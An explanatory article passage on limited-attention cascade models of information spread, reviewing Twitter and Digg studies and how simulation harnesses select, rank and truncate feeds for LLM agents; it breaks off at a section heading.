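# Limited-attention cascade models and the spread of information among AI agents

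## What a cascade, a feed and an AI agent are

Limited-attention cascade models describe mathematically how messages such as news and links spread through a network whose members notice only part of what reaches them. Researchers developed them in the 2010s, largely to explain why most posts on platforms such as Twitter (now X) travel one step from their source or not at all. Software agents built on large language models now read and post on networks too. The models are based on the limits of human attention, so it is an open question how much of them applies to these agents.

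A person and an AI agent can both miss the same post, such as a warning about a faulty phone charger, but for different reasons. If a person follows 200 accounts and each posts five times a day, 1,000 posts arrive daily. A warning that came in eight hours before the person opens the app has more than 300 newer posts above it, so someone who stops scrolling after 50 won't see it. An AI agent's software might instead give it 40 posts at once, as a single block of text. The agent's language model processes all 40, but if the warning isn't among them, the agent can't scroll down to find it unless someone has built it a tool for doing so.

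In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) generated 15,000 agents of this kind, all running on the language model GPT-4o-mini, and analysed the 13,835 that took at least one action. In each of 20 rounds, an agent received 40 real Twitter posts, newest first, each with its author, time and numbers of likes, reposts and comments. The model received the whole feed in one call and returned all its likes, comments, reposts and follows together. Li and colleagues point out that people instead scroll and scan. If people and agents both favour the top of a feed, they may therefore do so for different reasons.

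### The basic terms

A feed is the ordered list of items that a platform or program presents to a reader. An exposure occurs when an item arrives in the reader's feed, whether or not the reader notices it. The item's visibility is the probability that the reader notices it. The person in the example was exposed to the charger warning, but its visibility was near zero. Resharing an item means passing it on to one's own followers, which exposes them to it. An information cascade, or cascade, is the chain that forms when readers reshare an item after seeing that others did. A popularity cue is any displayed sign of earlier choices, such as a count of likes, votes or reshares.

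An LLM agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can read inputs, take an action such as posting or forwarding, see the result and continue. The surrounding software is called the harness, or scaffold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic LLM as a language model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and where it keeps its state. Memory also depends on the harness, so an agent that saw the charger warning yesterday may have no record of it today. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing agent memory, distinguishes harnesses that fetch stored notes before every turn from those that leave the model to request them.

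The context window is the maximum amount of text a language model can take in at one step. Forty tweet-length posts fill only a small part of a current model's window. When a post fails to reach an agent like those of Li and colleagues, the cause is more likely to be a limit someone wrote into the harness than the model's capacity.

### Two models in which attention plays no part

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) presents two models of spread that are still the usual starting points. Neither has a term for whether a reader notices anything.

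In the independent cascade model, a person who has just shared an item gets a single chance to pass it to each contact who has not. The attempt succeeds with some probability p, whatever has happened before. (The general version lets p differ from one pair of people to the next.) A reader with n sharing contacts has therefore had n separate chances, and the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

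1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05, the chance of a reshare is 5 percent after one exposure, 40 percent after ten and 92 percent after fifty. Each additional exposure raises the overall chance, and the tenth is as likely to cause a reshare as the first.

Kempe and colleagues also describe an equivalent process that tosses all the coins in advance and marks each link between two people as live or blocked. The item then reaches exactly the people connected to the original poster by a path of live links, so the order in which people share has no effect on who ends up with it. This is a strong assumption for a feed, where a post shared overnight may be under hundreds of others by morning. It fits some agents better. An LLM agent with no memory of earlier rounds, shown the same post in the same surroundings with no counts attached, would come close to satisfying it, because each call to the model is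 an independent draw.

Like models of disease, the independent cascade model has a tipping point. *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (Lerman, 2016) explains that outbreaks die out when p is below a critical value and can reach a sizeable part of the network when p is above it. The critical value is the inverse of the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table of who links to whom, so it depends only on the shape of the network. Recorded cascades on Twitter and the news-voting site Digg are far smaller than the model predicts.

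In a threshold model, a reader acts once enough of their contacts have. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), a reader with k contacts adopts a behaviour when at least a fraction φ of them have adopted it. At φ = 0.1, a reader with 10 contacts needs one of them to have adopted it, and a reader with 200 needs 20. Kempe and colleagues give each contact a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and a reader acts when the total weight of the contacts who have acted reaches that reader's threshold, a random number between 0 and 1. If all k contacts have the same weight, 1/k, the chance that a reader has acted by the time m of them have is m/k.

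The two models give very different chances of a reshare when ten of a reader's contacts have shared an item. Under the independent cascade model with p = 0.05, the chance is 40 percent whether the reader has 10 contacts in total or 200. Under the threshold model with equal weights, it is 100 percent for a reader with 10 contacts and 5 percent for a reader with 200.

A threshold model produces weak responses from well-connected readers even without a limit on attention. Watts's explanation is that people who receive many signals give less weight to each one they read. In the limited-attention account, they respond weakly because they never read some of the posts. Records of who shared what often fit both explanations, so telling them apart requires knowing which posts each reader saw.

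Measuring how readers respond to their contacts is easier with LLM agents, because the researcher writes the input. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, note that threshold models assumed either that readers respond to the fraction of their contacts who shared or that they respond to the number. With an agent, the researcher can put both figures in a prompt and repeat the query enough times to estimate how often the agent shares. This gives a response function f(m, k), the probability that a reader shares an item when m of the reader's k contacts have shared it. The independent cascade and threshold models each assume a shape for this function.

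### The informational cascade of economics

Economists use a similar name for something narrower. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants and 100 diners who arrive one at a time. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A, at 51 percent to 49. Each diner also has a private hint. All hints are equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 favour B. The one diner whose hint favours A arrives first and picks A. The second diner can infer that hint from the choice. The two diners' hints cancel out, so the second diner follows general opinion and also picks A. The second diner would have picked A with either hint, so the third diner learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. Everyone eats at A, although the hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

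Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named informational cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and defined them as occurring when an individual's action does not depend on their private signal. In their simplest case, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p, sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and tosses a coin when the evidence balances. Suppose p = 0.6 and the first two people adopt. The third adopts even with an unfavourable signal, because the chance that adopting is right is still 53 percent. From then on, choices carry no new information. The chance that no cascade has begun after n people (n even) is (p − p²)^(n/2), which is 24 percent after two people and below 0.1 percent after ten. The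 paper's formulas imply that about 37 percent of these cascades settle on the wrong action, only slightly below the 40 percent error rate of a person deciding alone.

People can act alike without being in an informational cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, uses "herd" for any case in which everybody acts alike from some point on. People who could see each other's signals would also end up making the same choice, and it would be the right one.

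A thousand copies of one language model may all pick the same post because they are copies, which is a further reason for caution with AI agents. Herding means that choices move towards what others chose. To show it, an experimenter needs an independent baseline, which is the set of choices the same population makes without seeing what others chose.

An informational cascade requires readers to see others' choices and draw conclusions from them, but spread limited by attention does not. Banerjee's diners see every earlier choice and draw the rational conclusion, but choices after the first carry no information, so the 99 hints in favour of B never reach anyone except the diners who hold them. The person with the charger warning buried under 300 posts has drawn no conclusion about it. Hiding the popularity cues would affect the two cases differently. An informational cascade cannot start if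 readers can't see earlier choices, while a post at the bottom of the feed stays there. Software for agents can hide these cues with one line of code. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) leaves the number of comments off every post in its simulation to suppress "social-proof amplification", though a marker still shows whether a post has any comments.

### Three assumptions about attention

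In Lerman's account, a reshare takes two steps. A reader has to discover an item in the feed and then decide to pass it on. Three assumptions specify how these steps work.

1. Position governs discovery. People look at the top of a list more than at the rest, so an item's place changes the chance that they choose it, whatever the item contains. This change is a position effect.
2. Readers divide their attention among their sources. Someone who follows more accounts receives more items, each item sinks faster, and the response to any one of them falls.
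3. Visible popularity raises response. A reader who sees that many others liked or shared an item is more likely to share it.

Whether a reader notices an item can matter more than anything in the item itself. If a reader notices only one exposure in ten, the effective p in the earlier example drops from 0.05 to 0.005, and the chance of a reshare after ten exposures drops from about 40 percent to about 5 percent.

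For people, the first two assumptions have an obvious basis in limited time. An agent that receives 40 posts in one call does not get tired partway through. It may still favour the top posts or respond less as the feed grows, but the cause would have to lie in the language model, its instructions or the harness. The harness alone can limit responses. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) simulates a platform where an agent sees ten posts at each step and may repost one of them, share a news headline instead, or do nothing. Because the posts compete for a single repost, the average chance of a repost cannot exceed 10 percent per post, however thoroughly the model reads all ten. Baumann and Starnini's agents see one post per query, so the post has no position and no competitors. Their set-up can test how agents respond to other people's choices but is of little use for studying discovery.

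### Agents at work and agents imitating people

Much of the evidence on how agents respond to feeds comes from agents that researchers told to behave like people. Li and colleagues gave each agent an age, a gender and a level of education and instructed it to act naturally as a Twitter user. Baumann and Starnini told theirs to act as a user who tries to maximise engagement. An agent deployed to do work instead has a task, such as reading a company's incoming messages and forwarding reports of faults to an engineer. That agent has a reason to forward the charger warning even if it is at the bottom of a list and has no likes, while an agent playing a bored commuter has no such reason.

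When an agent imitating a person prefers popular posts, the model may be treating popularity as evidence of quality. It may also be portraying people, whose taste for popular things appears throughout the text that language models learn from. An accurate portrayal is useful for predicting what human users do, but it is weak evidence of how the same model would sort an inbox. The instruction to maximise engagement is a third possible explanation, since siding with whatever its contacts already support is an obvious way for an agent to pursue that goal.

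Some agents do both, such as those in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), which play a Twitter user to examine how a platform tailors its feed. They see posts one at a time and decide how to respond to each, whereas the agents of Li and colleagues saw 40 at once. Their instructions require them to follow an author, like a post or open the replies at least once in every five posts. An agent that obeys will react to at least 20 percent of its feed, even if nothing in the feed suits its persona. The agents are not permitted to repost, so they could not start a cascade however interesting they found a post.

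## What Twitter and Digg records show about human attention

Most of the evidence for the limited-attention account comes from the activity logs of two websites, Digg in 2009 and Twitter in 2010. On Digg, users submitted links to news stories and voted for the ones they liked. Both sites let people follow one another and showed each user the recent posts or votes of the people they followed, newest first. Researchers could download records of who followed whom and the time of every vote or tweet, so they could work out which items had arrived in a person's feed, but not which ones the person had looked at.

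### Small cascades on Digg

In *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011) traced the votes for 3,553 stories that reached Digg's front page in June 2009. For most stories, the cascade that began with the submitter reached fewer than 0.1 percent of the site's roughly 139,000 active users. The cascade for a story on Michael Jackson's death reached about 5 percent.

Digg called the people a user followed "friends". When exactly one friend had voted for a story, 1.3 percent of users voted for it too. The critical value of the transmission probability p for Digg's network was about 0.6 percent, so under the independent cascade model a typical story should have reached a large part of the site. The model could produce cascades of the observed size only if p were in a very narrow band near the critical value for almost every story.

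The independent cascade model overestimated the effect of repeated exposure, which was common. About 63 percent of exposed users had more than one friend who voted for the story. With p = 0.013, the model predicts a 12 percent chance that a user votes after ten friends have voted. The observed chance was roughly a tenth of that, little more than after a single friend's vote. Ver Steeg and colleagues then simulated users who respond to the first exposure with a fixed probability and ignore all later ones. The resulting cascades were about a tenth the size of those under the independent cascade model and closely matched the real ones.

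Ver Steeg and colleagues took the weak influence of a tenth recommendation as a basic difference between how information and disease spread. Lerman and Nathan Hodas later traced much of that weakness to the story's position on the page. Their argument starts with a simpler case, in which a person receives a link only once.

### One exposure on Twitter

Hodas and Lerman (2012), in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, started with a live sample of 20 to 30 percent of all Twitter activity over three weeks in autumn 2010. They kept the tweets that contained a web link, then searched Twitter for every other tweet with the same links to get each link's full history. This gave them over 3 million tweets, 70,000 distinct links and a follower graph of almost 700,000 users.

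They then removed links whose history looked like spam or an automated campaign, which left 2,072 links and 1,337,000 retweets. Their 2014 paper uses the same three-week collection but gives 213,000 retweets for about 2,000 links, so the two papers' counts can't be pooled.

To reconstruct exposures, Hodas and Lerman sorted the tweets of each link by time. A user counted as exposed once someone they followed had tweeted the link. If the user later tweeted the same link, that counted as a retweet, even if they had found the link in a newspaper. The response rate is the fraction of exposed users who retweeted.

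Repeated exposures complicate this, so Hodas and Lerman first looked only at users who received a link exactly once. If n is the number of accounts a user follows, their fitted chance of a retweet is

0.22 n^0.21 / (n + 0.53)

This gives 3.4 percent for someone who follows 10 accounts, 0.58 percent for someone who follows 100 and 0.09 percent for someone who follows 1,000. The percentage falls mainly because the denominator divides the response among the n sources. The factor n^0.21 corrects for the fact that people who follow more accounts also use Twitter more.

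Hodas and Lerman (2013), in *Attention and Visibility in an Information-Rich World*, estimate that the number of posts a user receives grows as n^1.14, where n is the number of accounts followed. Lerman attributes the faster-than-linear growth to a regularity of social networks, that the people a user follows are on average more active than the user. At that rate, someone who follows 1,000 accounts receives about 190 times as many posts as someone who follows 10, and is about 36 times less likely to retweet any one of them. If links received once are typical of the whole feed, the person following 1,000 accounts still retweets about five times as much in total, so attention is not quite a fixed budget divided among more posts.

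The same 2013 paper repeats the measurement on Digg. After dividing by user activity, Hodas and Lerman found that the response to a story also fell as the number of friends increased.

Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf (2014) reached a partly different answer with a larger data set in *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions*. They rebuilt the feeds of 5.7 million active users from public tweets posted between July and September 2009. They counted the tweets each user received per hour, which measures information load more directly than the number of accounts followed. Up to about 30 tweets an hour, the chance that a user retweeted any one of them stayed nearly constant. Above that rate, the chance fell in proportion to the rate raised to the power −0.65, so ten times as many tweets cut it to between a fifth and a quarter of its previous value.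 About 10 percent of active users were above the threshold, and they produced 45 percent of all retweets.

The two studies give fairly similar results for busy feeds. For large n, Hodas and Lerman's formula falls roughly as n^−0.79, not far from the n^−0.65 reported by Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues. The results differ for quiet feeds. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues found almost no decline below a threshold of 30 tweets an hour, which corresponds to about 100 followed accounts, whereas Hodas and Lerman's formula drops by a factor of six between 10 accounts and 100. The difference is relevant to AI agents because a flat response followed by a drop points to a limit on capacity, while a decline that begins with the first few sources suggests that posts compete at any volume.

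Overloaded users also divided their attention unevenly. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues found that among people who followed more than about 100 accounts, those who followed ten times as many accounts ever retweeted only about twice as many. An average over all followed accounts therefore obscures the difference between the small group a user still reads and the large group the user mostly ignores.

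### How quickly a post fades

Dividing attention among sources lowers the overall chance that a user responds. Hodas and Lerman's second factor is when the response comes. Among Twitter users who received a link once and retweeted it, the most common delay was about two minutes, roughly the time it takes to open the page and read it. After that, the chance of a retweet at any given moment fell approximately as the delay to the power −1.15, so a retweet was about 14 times less likely at 100 minutes than at 10 minutes.

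People who had not received the link from anyone they followed tweeted it at a roughly constant rate for the first hour after it appeared. That rate then fell much more slowly than the retweet rate, with an exponent of about −0.5. Hodas and Lerman used this comparison to check that most of their "retweets" were responses to the feed and not chance discoveries of the same link elsewhere.

They interpret the fall as a loss of visibility, as new posts push the link down the feed. If so, the fall should be steeper for people who follow many accounts, because their feeds move faster. Users who followed more than 250 accounts did make a larger share of their retweets early than those who followed under 10. The typical delay was also shorter for users who followed more accounts.

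Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues reconstructed users' feeds and found that users were less than a tenth as likely to retweet a post below the hundredth place as one in the top ten. But among overloaded users, the typical delay before a retweet began to rise again with the number of incoming tweets, which a simple account of scrolling doesn't predict. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that these users had stopped relying on the feed and found posts in other ways, such as visiting the profiles of favourite accounts.

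A post's content also mattered, but less than one might expect. Hodas and Lerman estimated how interesting each link was from how people responded when they received it once, correcting for how many accounts they followed. Among similarly interesting links, the number of people who tweeted each one varied by up to five orders of magnitude.

### One model for two sites

Hodas and Lerman (2014), in *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, combined these pieces into a model of repeated exposure and applied it to both sites. The model gives the probability that a user shares an item in the next short interval of time. Suppose the user follows n accounts and has received the item m times, with t₁ the time since the first arrival, t₂ the time since the second, and so on. For Twitter, the probability is

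P₀ · F(m) · [1 − (1 − D(n)·T(t₁, n)) · (1 − D(n)·T(t₂, n)) · … · (1 − D(n)·T(tₘ, n))] + v

The terms are as follows.

- T(t, n) is the visibility that remains after time t. Hodas and Lerman took it from the recorded delays, and it falls faster for users with a larger n.
- D(n) is the division among sources, measured from users who received a link once. The 2014 paper fits it afresh as 0.3 n^0.16/(n + 0.55), which gives 4.1, 0.62 and 0.09 percent for 10, 100 and 1,000 accounts, close to the earlier formula.
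- F(m) is the social enhancement factor. It states how many times more likely a user is to respond after m exposures than visibility alone would predict, and F(1) is 1 by definition.
- P₀ scales the result to the general level of activity on the site, and v is a small constant for people who find the item by some other route.

The part in square brackets is the independent cascade formula with the fixed chance p replaced by D(n)·T(t, n). Each exposure therefore has its own chance of success, which shrinks as the post ages and as the reader follows more accounts.

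Digg needs a different formula because its page worked differently. When a second person retweeted a link on Twitter, the link appeared again at the top of their followers' feeds. When a second friend voted for a story on Digg, the story stayed where the first vote had put it, and a badge beside it showed how many friends had voted. Later votes therefore gave a Digg user no new place in the feed where they might notice the story. Only the time since the first vote enters:

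F(m) · [P₀ · D(n)·T(t₁, n) + v]

with every quantity estimated again from Digg's own data.

Suppose one friend shares a story, a second friend shares it three hours later, and the user opens the site five minutes after that. If visibility falls with age as a power law with exponent −1.15 on both sites, the older copy is about 1/64 as visible as the newer one. A Twitter user has both copies in the feed, while a Digg user has only the older one, with a "2" beside it. That badge would have to raise the response about 64-fold for the Digg user to be as likely to share the story as the Twitter user.

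This explains the puzzle of the tenth recommendation. By the time ten friends had voted for a story on Digg, it was usually far down the feed. The badge made users who found the story much more likely to vote, but few found it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the 2013 preprint of *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, the estimated enhancement factor rises to about 100 on Digg for stories with many votes from friends. It stays below 2 on Twitter, which did not show such a count at the time.

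Hodas and Lerman tested the model on data they had not used to fit it, predicting whether a user would act in the next 30 seconds. They measured the average error as a percentage of the observed rate, weighting each case by how often it occurred.

| Site | Error of the full model | Error without the enhancement factor |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Digg | 1.5% | 12.2% |

Visibility and the division of attention among sources account for nearly all of the model's predictive power on Twitter. On Digg, leaving out the popularity cue makes the forecasts very inaccurate. The forecasts cover the next half minute and use the actual record of exposures up to that point, so they don't test whether the model could predict the final size of a cascade.

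The factor of 100 on Digg can't be attributed to the badge alone. Hodas and Lerman mention that votes may also have made a story easier to find elsewhere on the site, for example when users sorted stories by popularity. Their averages over all stories also can't correct for differences between the stories themselves. A story that 20 of someone's friends voted for is probably better, or closer to that person's taste, than one that a single friend voted for. F(m) includes any such difference, along with any error in the visibility term. A later section covers experiments that avoid this problem by assigning the displayed counts at random.

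Digg users do seem to have reacted to the badge in one respect. A given number of friends' votes raised the response more for users with few friends than for users with many, as if people judged the count against the number of friends who could have voted, which resembles the threshold model.

### Why repeated exposure looked harmful

Some early studies found that the chance of sharing rose and then fell as the number of exposures grew. The peak came after about five exposures for hashtags on Twitter and about 50 for the links in the 2012 data. People seemed to grow tired of things they saw too often.

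Lerman argues that the fall in the curve comes from averaging over different kinds of reader. Someone who follows 10 accounts can't receive a link from 20 of them, so the right-hand end of the curve contains only people who follow many accounts, and they are less likely to respond to any given link.

An example using the 2012 formula can show the size of the effect. It assumes that half the readers follow 10 accounts, half follow 1,000, and every exposure is an independent chance, so more exposure always helps.

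| Followed accounts that shared the link | Response of readers who follow 10 | Response of readers who follow 1,000 | Average of all readers in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 0.09% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 15.8% | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| 20 | (not possible) | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The average response falls from 8.1 percent at the fifth exposure to 1.9 percent at the twentieth, even though the response rises down both middle columns and nobody in this example has tired of the link.

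When Hodas and Lerman split their users by the number of accounts followed, the response rose with exposure in each group over most of the range. A slight fall remained beyond about 50 exposures, which they attribute partly to remaining differences within the groups and partly to the end of the data collection, because a person whose fiftieth exposure came on the last day had no time left to retweet. *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies* (2015) repeated the analysis on a random sample of users and again found a rise followed by a fall, with the fall beginning at about the twentieth exposure. The relationship was stronger for users who followed fewer accounts, which is consistent with Lerman's explanation but doesn't prove it.

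Any study that pools agents with feeds of different lengths could fall into the same trap.

### Rival explanations

Among users who received a link once, Hodas and Lerman found that the chance of a retweet depended on how long ago the link had arrived in the user's feed. The chance stayed nearly the same whether the link was new to Twitter or had first appeared there up to ten days earlier. If novelty decay, the loss of a link's appeal as it ages, were behind the fall over time, older links should have got a weaker response even when they had only just arrived in someone's feed.

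In 2008, an error at Google News put a six-year-old story about United Airlines filing for bankruptcy protection among its top stories, and the airline's share price collapsed.

One weakness of the test is that its older links are unusually durable, because links that people still tweet after ten days are the ones that have kept their appeal. The test also can't show whether Digg stories lose novelty, because the Digg votes that Hodas and Lerman used all fell within 24 hours of a story's submission, which they call too short a period to detect such a loss.

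The threshold model is a more serious alternative, since it also predicts that well-connected people respond weakly. It fits the Twitter data. When Hodas and Lerman plotted the response against the number of tweets received divided by the number of accounts followed, the curves for light, medium and heavy users nearly coincided. On Digg, the response fell sharply as the fraction of friends who had voted rose, which is the opposite of what a threshold model predicts. Hodas and Lerman conclude that neither the threshold model nor the independent cascade model can account for both sites, but that a model with visibility can. Because the two sites treated repeats so differently, this comparison is probably the best evidence in these records that page layout matters.

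The 2014 paper also claims that, after accounting for visibility, sharing is a "simple contagion", meaning that the chance of a response keeps rising with each exposure. In complex contagion, by contrast, people need to see something from several different sources before they act. Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas on Twitter in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*. They used 39 automated accounts, with about 25,000 followers in total, to release hashtags that nobody had used before. They then fitted a model of each kind of contagion, allowing in both for tweets that followers never saw. The complex model, which counts distinct sources, fitted better no matter how likely they assumed followers were to see a tweet.

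This is evidence against a purely simple account, but it doesn't settle the matter. In their simple model, Mønsted and colleagues gave every user the same chance of noticing every tweet, whereas under the limited-attention account, that chance varies. The model predicted too few retweets after a few exposures and too many after many exposures. Crowded feeds would produce this pattern of errors if the people who followed many of the automated accounts also followed many other accounts. Mønsted and colleagues also didn't randomly assign how many of their accounts each person followed.

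Differences between cases can also create the opposite illusion, making a simple contagion look complex. *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings* (2023) shows that this happens when something spreads more easily in some settings than in others and the analysis ignores the difference. Settings where transmission is easy fill up with people who have already caught the thing, so a high count is partly a sign of an easy setting. Curves of response against exposure therefore can't identify the mechanism by themselves. The records are good evidence that visibility shapes what people share, but they don't establish how people weigh several sources once they have noticed them.

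### What nobody observed

None of these studies recorded what people saw. Lerman acknowledges that a post's position when a user responded was unknown, and that its age was used as a proxy. The visibility term T comes from the timing of retweets and votes, so it combines how often people open the site, how far they scroll and how long they take to read. If users saw old posts but felt it was too late to retweet them, the curve would look the same. The novelty test doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the age of the link, not the age of the friend's tweet.

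Nothing was randomised either, and people who follow 1,000 accounts differ from people who follow 10 in many ways besides the length of their feeds. Some may follow accounts out of politeness and never intend to read them. The comparison of Twitter with Digg has a similar problem. Retweeting a link differs from voting for a story, and the Digg data contain only successful stories, those that later reached the front page.

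Both feeds were also chronological, so a post's position can't be separated from its recency in these data. Platforms that rank posts by predicted interest break this link, so the estimated decay rates should not be expected to hold there.

Newer data from the social network Bluesky fill one of these gaps. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users, and *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes one that shows posts about academic papers from the accounts a user follows. Because Greenwood and Garg run the feed, they know the order in which their software supplied the posts. They took the highest position each post had reached in a user's feed and counted the likes and reposts that came within 30 seconds of the user opening the feed. There were 5,201 likes and 1,046 reposts. Users were four times as likely to like a post that had been first as one that had never been higher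 than fifth. The relative drop was steeper for reposts.

Greenwood and Garg found the same pattern when they removed the 30-second limit, which favours the top of the feed because few people get far down in that time. Because Paper Skygest lists the newest posts first, the effects of position and recency are still mixed. Greenwood and Garg point out that someone may open the feed specifically to respond to a friend's new post about a paper. The fourfold gap may therefore overstate the effect of position alone. They also note that in an email list of economics papers whose order was close to random, being listed first raised views by only 33 percent.

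## How posts reach an AI agent

Nobody recorded which posts the users of Twitter and Digg saw. An AI agent's harness can easily make such a record by saving everything the model receives. Before a post reaches the model, the harness has to select it, rank it and find room for it, and can drop it at any of these steps.

Two papers describe the feeds in their simulations in enough detail to trace how a post reaches an agent. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes networks of 18 to 42 agents, one or two of which are instructed to persuade the others of a political position. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* describes a simulated forum where 20 to 40 agents running on different language models post and comment. Commercial harnesses may work differently, but they also have to fit many posts into a limited input.

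### From the platform to the prompt

The persuasion simulation always includes an agent's own posts and those of the accounts it follows, and includes any other post with probability 0.3. The forum simulation starts with every post on the site and removes those the agent has already commented on. The closest equivalent for a person is the set of accounts they follow. But a person who doesn't follow the author of the charger warning might still hear about it from a colleague or on the radio, while these agents have no other source of news.

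The harness then scores the candidates. In the persuasion simulation, the score depends on when a post appeared, how many likes, reposts and comments it has, and whether agents have reported it. In the forum simulation, the score of a post with at least one vote is

log₁₀(v) + t/800

where v is its net number of votes, t is the time of its creation in seconds, and a constant that is the same for every post has been left out. Ten times as many votes add 1 to the score, as does being 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) newer. The harness then adds random noise, drawn separately for each agent and post from a Gumbel distribution and multiplied by 5, and keeps the 20 posts with the highest totals. With this kind of noise, the chance that one post ends up above another is

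1 / (1 + e^(−d/5))

where d is its lead in the score. A post with ten times the votes of an equally old rival therefore ranks above it only 55 percent of the time, and a post with a hundred times the votes 60 percent. The designers added the noise to stop all the agents from gathering around the same few posts. It also means that popularity has little influence on what these agents receive.

The persuasion simulation keeps the ten highest-scoring posts, each with up to ten recent replies, reposts or quotations. If these don't fit in the model's context window, the harness drops the lowest-scoring entries until they do. The selection contains at most 110 short texts, or several thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The models in the study, from the GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 families, can take in far more, so when a post is left out, the ten-post limit is usually the reason. The forum simulation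 caps the input at 12,000 tokens because of how the researchers configured their servers.

People have a similar limit because they stop scrolling at some point. That point varies from day to day and depends on what they find. In the Twitter data of Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, posts far down the feed had a low but nonzero chance of being retweeted. In the persuasion simulation, the post in eleventh place has no chance, even if the ten above it are worthless.

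### A warning that never arrives

Suppose the platform in the persuasion simulation holds 30 posts. Twelve are by the agent or accounts it follows, and the other 18, including the charger warning, are by strangers. Eight of the 12 and six of the strangers' posts score higher than the warning. Suppose also that long replies leave room for only nine of the ten posts.

| Step | What has to happen for the warning to survive | Chance that it is still there |
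|---|---|---|
| Selection | The harness admits the warning | 30% |
| Ten-post limit | It also admits no more than one of the six higher-scoring posts by strangers | 12.6% |
| Token limit | It admits none of the six | 3.5% |

The model receives the warning in about one feed in 28. If the agent followed the author, the warning would always pass the first step, and its chance of reaching the model would rise to 12 percent. Under Hodas and Lerman's method, the agent would then count as exposed every time, and its failure to respond could look like a lack of interest, even though the model would not have received the warning in 88 percent of cases.

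### Inside the agent's turn

In the forum simulation, the message to the model opens with a recap of the agent's recent activity and a reminder of its persona, followed by posts from its most frequent contacts and then the ranked feed. The highest-ranked post is therefore partway through the input, and the lowest-ranked is closest to where the model starts writing. The bottom of the feed may be one of the better places for a post when the reader is a language model, although it is the worst place on a phone.

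This feed shows only the titles of posts. An agent has to call a tool to see the rest, much as a person has to click on a headline, so either could leave a warning titled "Quick heads-up" unread.

Responding takes people time and effort, which limits how many responses they make. In the forum simulation, the limit is set by rule. An agent gets at most six tool calls, and its turn ends with its first post or comment, so it can answer only one post per turn. The persuasion simulation has no such rule. Its harness calls the model once for its reasons and a plan and again for a list of actions, which could include reactions to everything in the agent's feed.

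Memory differs more between agents and people. The forum's recap covers the agent's own posts and comments, its main contacts and the replies it has received. If the agent read the charger warning but didn't answer it, the recap doesn't mention it. A person would forget such a post gradually and might still recognise it a week later.

The last limit is how often the agent checks again. Each forum agent has a 30 percent chance of getting a turn in any step, so it waits 3.3 steps on average, and there is a 17 percent chance that it gets no turn in five steps. Newer posts push the warning down in the meantime. People also leave gaps between visits, but they may return sooner when something important is happening, whereas the random draw takes no account of events. (The schedule on Moltbook, a platform for agents, comes up in a later section.)

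### Two meanings of attention

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as the ability to flexibly control limited computational resources. Attention has this sense in the limited-attention models, where time a person spends on one post is no longer available for the next.

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, attention is the name of a calculation. For each token, the network scores every earlier token and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, give the standard formula for the weight of token j when the network is processing token i:

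aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here q and k are lists of d numbers that the network computes from each token. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The weight determines how much of token j's content goes into the network's representation of token i.

The network does the same work to compute an attention weight of 0.001 as one of 0.9, so the weights don't measure effort, even though they add up to 1 like shares of a budget. Bu and colleagues point out that attention, unlike human memory, has lossless access to everything earlier in the input. Some recent models use sparse attention, which skips part of the input to save computation. Bu and colleagues also trained small transformers with artificial memory limits, such as a penalty for distance, to see whether these would predict human reading times better. None brought a statistically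 significant improvement.

There is still a kind of competition in the calculation. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight on the relevant text as

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the relevant text and the sum runs over everything else. If the relevant text scores 10 and 1,000 unrelated tokens score 0, its weight is 96 percent. Adding a single near-copy that also scores 10 cuts this to 49 percent. In Hodas and Lerman's formula for people, by contrast, each additional account lowers the response, whatever it posts about.

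Liu tested this on five small models, which had to recall a four-digit code that the text assigned to a word such as "river". With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the answer, one of the models stayed at least 96 percent accurate. Statements in the same format as the answer lowered its accuracy to between 11 and 21 percent. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the same word a different code.

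If this carries over to feeds, 39 posts on other subjects would do little to hide the charger warning, but one post that named a different charger as faulty could do a lot to hide it. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, because the language models had at most 3 billion parameters and larger ones may handle contradictions better.

### Why position matters to a model that processes everything

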